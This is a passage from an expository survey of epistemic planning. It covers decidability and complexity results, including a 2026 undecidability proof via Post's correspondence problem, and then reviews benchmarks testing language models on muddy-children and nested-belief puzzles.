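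Suppose the goal is for both of them to know p without either knowing that the other knows. No public announcement achieves this, because if they learned p from one, it would become common knowledge. But the organiser can text Anne and then text Bill in the same way. The second message splits both *off* worlds again, so there are five worlds. In the actual one, both agents know p, Anne considers it possible that Bill got no text, and Bill considers it possible that Anne got none. Aucher and Bolander solve the same task in *Undecidability in Epistemic Planning* (2013), using messages that leave the other agent convinced that nothing has happened. That version needs more general structures because the other agent's belief is false.

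A public announcement is an epistemic action with only one possible event, so it can delete worlds but never copy them. An action with two possible events can double the number of worlds, and a planner may use it repeatedly.

### Why the search may never end

*DEL-based Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Charrier and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the growth with the coordinated attack problem. Two generals, Anne and Bill, will win only if they attack at the same time. Anne has decided to attack at dawn and sends a messenger to tell Bill, but the enemy may capture the messenger. If the messenger gets through, Bill can send him back with a confirmation, which Anne can confirm in turn, and so on.

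Two epistemic actions describe the messenger's trips, one for each direction. Each has two possible events, "the messenger arrives" and "the enemy captures him", which the sender cannot tell apart. The starting epistemic model has two worlds, and each successful trip adds one. The worlds form a chain like the one for the lost emails. Anne's decision to attack never becomes common knowledge, because the world where she has not decided to attack always remains at the far end of the chain.

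The plan existence problem asks whether any finite sequence of the given actions reaches the goal from the given starting epistemic model. Each action must be possible at the point where it is taken, and a plan may repeat actions. If a plan exists, a program can find it by trying all sequences in order of length, computing each product and checking the goal each time. If no plan exists, this search can go on forever, because there may be infinitely many situations to visit. For the tiling question behind APAL, a search can instead confirm every "no" but can go on forever when the answer is "yes".

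### Which planning problems a program can decide

The answer depends on the events' conditions and on whether events can change facts. In the table, conditions are "separate" if no two of them can be true together, so at most one event fits any world.

| Conditions on events | Do events change facts? | Plan existence |
|---|---|---|
| Public announcements | No | NP-complete |
| Separate | No | NP-complete |
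| Separate | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Plain facts only | No | PSPACE-complete |
| Plain facts only | Yes, depending only on other facts | Decidable, but the known methods are non-elementary |
| Modal depth up to 1 | Yes | Undecidable |
| Modal depth up to 2 | No | Undecidable |
| Modal depth up to 1 | No | Undecidable, proved in 2026 |

When every announcement is public, a plan never needs more steps than there are worlds, because each announcement that changes anything removes at least one world, as in the Russian cards problem. A program can check a plan this short in polynomial time, so the planning problem is in NP.

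Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber, in *Complexity Results in Epistemic Planning* (2015), show that deciding whether a plan exists is also as hard as any problem in NP, even if people announce only plain facts. Take any propositional formula, such as "(p or q) and not (p and q)". Let every fact be false in the actual world, and for each fact add a world where only that fact is true. Anne cannot tell any of these worlds apart. The permitted announcements are "p is false", "q is false" and so on, and each deletes one world. The goal is the original formula with "Anne considers p possible" in place of p, and likewise for the other facts. Announcing that a fact is false therefore has the same effect on the goal as making that fact false in the original formula, so a plan exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

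Even when some information is private, the epistemic model does not grow if at most one of the possible events can occur in each world. Suppose Anne opens a letter in front of Bill, who sees that she reads it but not what it says. The possible events are "she reads yes" and "she reads no", and only one of them can occur in any given world, so opening the letter removes some of Anne's uncertainty without copying any worlds. The text message does make copies, because *text* and *no text* can both occur in a world where the meeting is off.

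If conditions mention only facts and no event changes a fact, the epistemic model can grow, but the order of the actions doesn't matter. Texting Bill first and Anne second gives the same result as texting Anne first. Tomasz Sadzik proved in 2006 that for an action with m possible events and a goal of modal depth d, repeating the action more than m^d times doesn't change whether the goal holds. In the example, each action has two events and the goal has depth 2, so four uses of each are enough. A program therefore has to test only 25 combinations, from zero to four texts for each person. In larger problems the number of repetitions can be exponential, but a program can write it compactly and check the goal without listing the worlds, which keeps the problem in PSPACE.

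When events change facts, as in the coordinated attack, their order does matter. Bolander and colleagues present a solution that treats each world as a string, made up of a starting world followed by the events that have occurred since. Whether another event can follow depends only on which facts are true at that point, and there are finitely many combinations of facts. A finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads a string one symbol at a time, can therefore recognise the possible strings. Another automaton reads two strings side by side and checks, symbol by symbol, whether Anne can tell them apart.

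A program can use these parts to build an automaton for each piece of the goal, including those with knowledge operators, and finally one that accepts exactly the plans that work. It then only has to check whether this last automaton accepts any plan. The method also produces a shortest plan and can be used to determine whether infinitely many plans work.

### Using situations as a computer's memory

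When conditions mention knowledge, a growing epistemic model can encode a computer's memory, and events can carry out its instructions. Bolander and Andersen used this in 2011 to prove that plan existence is undecidable. Their proof uses three agents, and events that change facts write the symbols on a Turing machine's tape.

Aucher and Bolander then showed that two agents are enough and that events need not change any facts. They encode a machine with two counters, which can only add one to a counter, subtract one, test for zero and jump to another line of its program. No program can decide for every such machine whether it ever stops. Each counter is the length of a chain of worlds, and the length of a third chain records the current line. Each instruction has epistemic actions that lengthen or shorten the chains. To identify the current line, the actions' conditions must measure the third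 chain from its end, so they nest as many knowledge operators as that chain has steps. In 2016 Charrier, Maubert and Schwarzentruber found an encoding that nests knowledge operators only two deep.

The depth of conditions hardly matters when events can change facts. One action can record "Anne knows p" as a new fact, and the next can test whether Bill knows that fact, so conditions of depth 1 can replace conditions of any depth. If events can't change facts, actions can't record knowledge this way, and a condition of depth 1 depends only on a world and the worlds one step away from it. In 2020 Bolander and colleagues showed that public announcements of depth 1 are enough to make planning undecidable when the other events can change facts and have conditions about facts alone, but they left open the case where no event changes a fact.

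### The last case: building two chains and trimming them

Achilleos (2026), in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, settles this case with Emil Post's correspondence problem, which has been known to be undecidable since 1946. The input is a list of blocks, each with one string of bits on top and another below. The question is whether you can line up blocks, using each as often as you like, so that the top and bottom rows spell the same string. Here is a small example:

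| Block | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 10 | 00 |
| 3 | 011 | 11 |

The order 1, 3, 2, 3 works, because both rows spell 101110011.

For any list of blocks, Achilleos constructs a planning problem that has a plan exactly when the blocks have a solution. There is an action for adding each block, one for switching to the second stage, and three for trimming. Two agents are enough, and we can again call them Anne and Bill. The epistemic model contains a chain of worlds for each row. After block 1 the chains look like this:

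```
top    ─Bill─ 1 ─Anne─ #
bottom ─Bill─ 1 ─Anne─ # ─Bill─ 0 ─Anne─ # ─Bill─ 1 ─Anne─ #
```

Anne cannot tell the actual world from the worlds *top* and *bottom*, where the chains begin. A line between two worlds has no direction, so separators (#) are used to show which way a chain runs. Going outwards, Anne's line always connects a bit to its separator, and Bill's connects that separator to the next bit.

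Events here do not change facts, so they cannot mark a world 0 or 1. They can only copy worlds that already have the right mark. Each chain therefore ends in a stock of worlds marked 0, 1, # and *end*, which neither agent can tell apart. Bill also cannot tell these worlds from the chain's last separator.

Adding block 3 to the top row means adding 0, 1 and 1. The action has six events for this row's new symbols, in the order 0, #, 1, #, 1, #. The first event's condition is "this world is in the top row, it is marked 0, and Anne considers *end* possible", which only the 0 in the stock meets. The 1 in the stock meets the conditions of both the third and fifth events, so the product contains two copies of that world. The order of the copies depends on which events Anne and Bill can tell apart. Another event copies the entire stock and places it after the last new separator, ready for the next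 block. Every world already in the chain meets the condition of one event and is kept unchanged.

None of these conditions needs nested knowledge operators, because all the changes happen next to the stock. For example, the old last separator is the one where Bill considers *end* possible and Anne does not. None of the conditions requires measuring the length of a chain.

The switch is a public announcement that deletes both stocks and a world marked *stage 1*. Nobody can add a block unless Anne considers a world with that mark possible. Events never create new marks, so nobody can add blocks after the switch. A world marked *empty* prevents a plan that uses no blocks. That world disappears when somebody adds the first block.

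The trimming actions are public announcements too, one for each of the marks 0, 1 and #. Every world in a chain has a companion marked *ok*. Trimming a 1 has these effects on the outermost world of each chain:

- If that world is a 1 and still has its companion, both disappear.
- If it is anything else, it stays and only its companion disappears.

A world that has lost its companion can never be removed, so after one wrong step the plan can no longer succeed. Formulas of modal depth 1 are again enough, because a bit is outermost if Anne considers no separator possible there, and a separator is outermost if Bill considers no bit possible there.

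The goal is for both chains to be gone, leaving *top* and *bottom* with their companions intact. For the example, this plan reaches it:

| Step | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Add block 1 | 1 | 101 |
| Add block 3 | 1011 | 10111 |
| Add block 2 | 101110 | 1011100 |
| Add block 3 | 101110011 | 101110011 |
| Switch to trimming | 101110011 | 101110011 |
| Trim #, then 1 | 10111001 | 10111001 |
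| Trim the other eight bits in the same way | empty | empty |

That makes 23 actions: four blocks, the switch, and 18 trims for nine bits and nine separators. The epistemic model starts with 15 worlds, has 77 when the trimming begins, and ends with five.

Suppose instead that a plan stops adding after block 1. Trimming # and then 1 leaves nothing in the top row and 10 in the bottom row. The next trim removes the companion of *top*, which is now the outermost world of its chain, and the goal can no longer be reached. Every successful plan must add blocks, switch, and then trim the same symbols from both rows until nothing is left. The two rows must therefore have been equal, so the blocks form a solution. A program that could decide whether a plan exists for these events would also decide Post's problem, which is undecidable, so no such program exists.

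The proof depends on events having overlapping conditions, as when several events copy the same 1 from the stock. If the conditions did not overlap, the chains could not grow, and the problem would be in NP. Achilleos concludes that modal depth may be the wrong measure of how hard a planning problem is. This fits a 2020 suggestion by Bolander and colleagues that planning is hard when situations can grow and events also depend on what agents know. If either feature is absent, a program can decide whether a plan exists.

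Planning is again easy when there is only one agent and she knows what she knows and what she doesn't. Worlds where the same facts hold can be merged, every action amounts to deleting worlds, and deciding whether a plan exists is NP-complete. Achilleos shows that the problem is undecidable, even with one agent, if she can fail to notice her own ignorance.

### What planners do instead

Several planners translate the problem into classical planning, where a situation is just a list of which facts are true. With n facts there are at most 2^n situations, and decades of work have gone into software that explores only the relevant ones. The translation treats "Anne knows whether p" as one more fact, which actions can switch on or off. Bolander and colleagues describe three such systems:

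- Kominis and Geffner (2015) allow public announcements, public changes of fact, and events like opening a letter in front of somebody. The translated problem is only polynomially longer.
- Muise and co-authors (2015) allow actions with a single event whose effects can depend on the situation. Their translation can be exponentially longer.
- Cooper and co-authors (2016) also use single events, and describe the whole situation by facts of the form "Anne knows whether p".

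The drawback is a narrower range of events. The first system does not cover the text message to Anne, because Bill cannot tell whether anything happened.

*A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)* (Burigana, Felli and colleagues, 2023) takes a second approach and restricts the logic, adding the axiom K_a K_b φ → K_b K_a φ for all pairs of agents. This means that if Anne knows that Bill knows something, then Bill knows that Anne knows it. The axiom limits the size of an epistemic model, if worlds that no formula can tell apart are counted as one, so the search is finite and plan existence is decidable. The planner has to reject any plan in which an event leads from a situation that satisfies the axiom to one that doesn't.

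The axiom suits teams whose members can see what the others do and say. It fails after the first message in the coordinated attack, when Bill knows that Anne knows about the attack but Anne doesn't know that he knows. The axiom still allows some private messages. It holds at every step of the two texts about the meeting, because from any world, following Anne's uncertainty and then Bill's leads to the same worlds as following Bill's and then Anne's.

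Burigana and colleagues show that the axiom holds in Kominis and Geffner's system and in the part of mA*, another planning language, that deals with knowledge. Whether plan existence is decidable for that part of mA* had been an open question. They also study a weaker axiom, which lets the agents swap places only after a fixed number of alternations, as in K_a K_b K_a K_b φ → K_b K_a K_b K_a φ. Under this axiom, planning remains decidable with two agents but is undecidable with three or more.

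A planner can also limit the length of the plan, for example to 20 actions. The search then always ends, and the problem is PSPACE-complete when the limit counts towards the length of the input. A "no" answer then means only that there is no plan within the limit.

Limiting the depth of reasoning works in a similar way. Given finitely many facts and agents, formulas of depth b can tell apart only finitely many situations, so a planner that ignores finer differences has a finite search. If the events' conditions mention only facts, setting b to the depth of the goal is enough for plans of any length. But each event whose condition has depth 1 uses up one level of depth, much as announcements do for Arthaud and Rinard's bounded agents. The 23-step plan above has a goal of depth 2, so a planner would have to start with a depth of 25 to be sure of judging it correctly. A planner that raises the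 limit one level at a time will eventually find a plan if one exists, but no limit is high enough to prove in every case that none exists.

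## Language models on muddy-children puzzles

The programs described so far take a problem in formal notation and follow a fixed procedure to solve it. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, receives the puzzle as a story in ordinary language and writes its answer piece by piece. It is not designed to list worlds or delete them. When it solves a muddy-children puzzle, it may have worked out what each child knows, or it may have recognised a famous riddle and applied the rule that usually solves it. To tell which, researchers need puzzles where that rule gives the wrong answer.

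### When counting muddy faces is not enough

In the standard puzzle, the muddy children all find out in the same round and the clean ones find out one round later. So a child who has just become able to answer can do so without thinking about what any other child knows. She is clean if somebody has already said "I know" and muddy otherwise.

The shortcut depends on every child seeing all the others. Suppose Alice and Bob are muddy and Carol is clean, as before, but each child sees only one other, and all three know who sees whom. The father says "at least two of you are muddy", which leaves the worlds MMM, MMC, MCM and CMM.

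| Child | Sees | Considers possible | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Carol, clean | MMC | "I know" | muddy |
| Bob | Alice, muddy | MMM, MMC, MCM | "I don't know" | muddy |
| Carol | Bob, muddy | MMM, MMC, CMM | "I don't know" | clean |

Bob and Carol each see one muddy face, have said "I don't know", and have heard Alice say "I know". By the shortcut, both would conclude that they are clean, which is wrong for Bob. No rule that uses only these counts can work, because the children have the same counts but need different answers.

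They differ in whom Alice can see. She sees only Carol, so she could have known in round 1 whether she was muddy only if Carol was clean. Her answer therefore rules out every world where Carol is muddy, leaving only MMC. To reach this conclusion, Bob has to work out what Alice would have known in each world he considers possible.

### Ten agents, seven stories

Earlier tests, including Sileo and Lernould's *MindGames* (2023), found that language models did poorly on muddy-children puzzles, and researchers often concluded that the models had memorised the riddle. In *Beyond Memorization*, Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) consider this explanation too simple. A model might also recognise the type of puzzle under a new story and apply the usual solution, which they call pattern-based reasoning. They built a benchmark that varies the story and the logic separately.

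Three of the seven stories are classics: the muddy children, wise men with coloured hats, and islanders who don't know their own eye colour. The other four are new. In one, a coach gives each gymnast a list of who else has reached the final, then announces that at least a certain number did. The others involve a safety inspection, a health screening and a singing contest. Every puzzle has ten agents. In the symmetric puzzles, everyone sees everyone else. In the asymmetric ones, a random table of zeros and ones, included in the prompt, determines who sees whom. Each story has 100 symmetric and 100 asymmetric puzzles, for a total of 1,400.

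The model plays one of the agents. It learns what the others answered in earlier rounds and has to say "Yes", "No" or "I don't know" about its own status. The question always comes in the first round where the agent can work out the answer, so "I don't know" is never correct. A program finds the right answers by eliminating possible worlds round by round.

Gabay and colleagues tested nine models, four of which did no better than guessing on the symmetric muddy children, where guessing gets about half the answers right. GPT-4 and Mistral Small scored 52%, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 48% and OLMo 3 7B 46%. OLMo answered "No" in 99% of cases. The table gives the other five models' results as macro F1 scores, which average over the "Yes" puzzles and the "No" puzzles and penalise both missed answers and false ones. A perfect score is 1.

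| Language model | Symmetric, classic stories | Symmetric, new stories | Asymmetric, classic stories | Asymmetric, new stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

Four of the five models solve nearly all the symmetric puzzles, and changing the story has little effect on their accuracy, so they are not just reciting a text they have seen. But solving these puzzles is weak evidence that a model can reason about nested knowledge, because it can solve every one of them just by noticing whether anyone has already said "I know".

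All five models do much worse on the asymmetric puzzles, and Gabay and colleagues distinguish three patterns. Qwen3 and Gemini do about equally badly whatever the story. GPT-5 nano does better with the classic stories, which suggests that it relies on recognising them. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 do better with the new stories, perhaps because a famous riddle leads them to give its usual solution where it doesn't apply.

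In the asymmetric puzzles, always answering "Yes" would score about 0.38 and choosing between "Yes" and "No" by coin toss about 0.5, so a model that scores 0.04 or 0.08 does much worse than guessing. It probably answered "I don't know" most of the time, or in a form that the scoring rejected. Too many "I don't know" answers would be excessive caution, which is a different fault from drawing a wrong conclusion.

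The prompt also requires the answer on the first line and the explanation below it, so a model that does no reasoning before its reply has to answer before working through the puzzle.

These puzzles are small for a conventional program. The father's remark in the asymmetric version is always "at least eight of you", which leaves 45 + 10 + 1 = 56 worlds. The checking program needs about 31,000 comparisons between worlds to process the first round, and fewer after that. The undecidability results for APAL concern satisfiability, which is a different task. They apply to a language model as much as to any other program, but they cannot explain a wrong answer about 56 worlds, and a perfect score on these puzzles would not bring anyone closer to deciding APAL.

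### Questions that only look deeply nested

Other benchmarks leave out the rounds of answers and use direct questions about what one person thinks another thinks. These questions are about beliefs, which, unlike knowledge, can be false. A question's order is usually the number of people it names, so "Where does Anne think Bill thinks Cath thinks the cake is?" is third-order.

Whether it needs third-order reasoning depends on the story. Suppose Anne, Bill and Cath together watch somebody put a cake in the cupboard. Cath leaves, and Anne and Bill watch the cake go into the fridge. Then Bill leaves too, and Anne moves the cake to the oven.

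| Question | Answer | Event that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Where does Anne think the cake is? | oven | the last move |
| Where does Anne think Bill thinks it is? | fridge | the move Anne and Bill watched |
| Where does Anne think Bill thinks Cath thinks it is? | cupboard | the one all three watched |

If everybody had stayed, the answer to all three questions would be "oven". An event that everyone openly watches becomes common knowledge, so adding another "thinks" to the question doesn't change the answer. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the number of different events behind these successive questions the effective order. It is three in the story above and one if nobody leaves.

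They then checked the highest-order questions in existing benchmarks. In Hi-ToM, a set of stories with questions up to fourth order, only 3 of the 120 fourth-order questions have an effective order of four. Only 36.2% of ToMi's second-order questions have an effective order of two, as do only 6.6% of the second-order questions they checked in ExploreToM. A respondent can also be right by accident, because the correct answer to 85% of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions is the same as the answer to a shorter question or the object's actual location.

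You and colleagues therefore wrote a benchmark of their own, HopToM, fixing who sees what before they wrote each story. It has 1,000 questions whose effective order equals the number of people named, and 800 easier control questions. These are the percentages of correct answers to the 1,000 questions when the models simply answer:

| Language model | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
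| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |

The slight rise in accuracy at fifth order for two of the models may be a result of how the stories are constructed. The innermost belief in these stories goes back to one of the earliest events, so a model that names an early location may be correct without having worked out the nested beliefs.

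People find the questions hard too. In a small pilot, participants answered 6.7% of the fourth-order questions correctly, compared with 41.7% of the fourth-order controls. However, they could not reread the stories, while the models' input included the text.

These scores are for models that answer straight away. When You and colleagues turned on extended thinking, which has the models reason at length before replying, the average score was 60.5% at fourth order and 57.9% at fifth.

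GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are successors of models that Gabay and colleagues tested. There seem to be no published scores for them on the asymmetric muddy children, and the drop in the first table may already be smaller for these models. HopToM tests something different, because it has no rounds of "I don't know" to learn from.

### Keeping the perspectives outside the answer

Several methods make the model build the characters' perspectives before it answers. SimToM first filters the story down to the events a character could observe. TimeToM gives each sentence a time and lists what each character believes at each point. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu et al., 2026) goes further with RecToM, which builds each perspective inside the previous one. For the cake question, RecToM would first write the whole story as a list of states. From that list it would make Anne's version, then the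 version she attributes to Bill, and from that, Cath's. When a character misses something, the method keeps the character's earlier belief. The last version contains the answer as a plain fact.

Lei and colleagues prove that this construction satisfies the usual laws for belief: a character's beliefs are consistent, and the character is aware of having them. RecToM answered all 400 questions from Hi-ToM correctly with both GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, while the best of the other methods reached 90.25% and 90.75%, respectively.

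This is weak evidence about deep nesting because few Hi-ToM questions are as deeply nested as their labels indicate. You et al. ran the same methods on Hi-ToM, the narrative half of HopToM, and their own benchmark, HopTrace. The table gives percentages averaged over four models.

| Method | Hi-ToM | HopToM, 4th order | HopToM, 5th order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing out the reasoning step by step | 73.3 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
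| TimeToM | 67.5 | 48.3 | 42.5 |
| RecToM | 72.0 | 45.0 | 41.3 |
| HopTrace | 84.9 | 70.3 | 81.0 |

The figures for RecToM with Gemini 3 Flash on Hi-ToM are hard to reconcile, as Lei and colleagues report 98.5% and You and colleagues report 67.5%. The two teams adapted the prompts and chose the questions separately. Hi-ToM's answer key may also contribute to the gap, since 138 of its 600 questions appear twice with two different official answers.

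In HopTrace, a language model reads the story once and records each event, who saw it, and who knew that they saw it. An ordinary program then finds the latest record that settles each step of the question. When You and colleagues supplied correct records for 90 questions, the program answered all of them correctly. With records written by the models, it answered 73.1% correctly, so the errors came from translating the story into records. When the language models applied the lookup rules themselves, accuracy dropped only slightly for GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 but fell to around 30% for the other two.

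Neither method would solve the muddy-children puzzle as it stands. Each gives a character one definite belief about where the cake is, whereas a muddy child's reasoning depends on the set of worlds she cannot rule out. The system that He and colleagues built keeps such a set. A language model classifies each remark in a conversation as one of eight operations, and a separate engine carries out the operation, deleting worlds when the remark is an observation. But their experiments measure whether models use the current version of a fact that has changed, so they do not show how well the system handles nested knowledge.

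### Three explanations for the errors

Gabay and colleagues attribute the models' failures to template matching, which fits the symmetric scores well. The asymmetric scores fit it less clearly, because those puzzles are also harder. Each includes a ten-by-ten table and two rounds of answers from named children, and all of them use the same announcement and the same round. Testing models on asymmetric puzzles as small as the one with Bob and Carol would help, because failures there would be hard to attribute to the amount of bookkeeping.

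You et al. found that two smaller models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, often went wrong by answering a shorter question than the one asked. At fourth order, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen3's were correct answers to a shorter question, such as what Anne thinks Bill thinks. When the researchers hid one paragraph of the story at a time, the paragraph that mattered most for these errors was usually the one that settles the shorter question, so the models were using the wrong paragraph even though the right one was available. This is a more specific problem than limited working memory, the obvious alternative, which would explain why extended thinking helps so much and why people who cannot reread a story do badly.

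Scores are partly distorted by the tests themselves, because shallow questions labelled as deep make them too high and unclear prompts make them too low. The prompt for the asymmetric muddy-children puzzle is unclear. The random table that sets who sees whom can let a child see her own forehead. In the example prompt that Gabay and colleagues print, children 4 to 7 can see their own, and they are the four who know in round 1 whether they are muddy. But according to the same prompt, the children rely only on what they see of the *other* children. Child 5 sees nobody else, so a model that took this literally could not explain how she knew.
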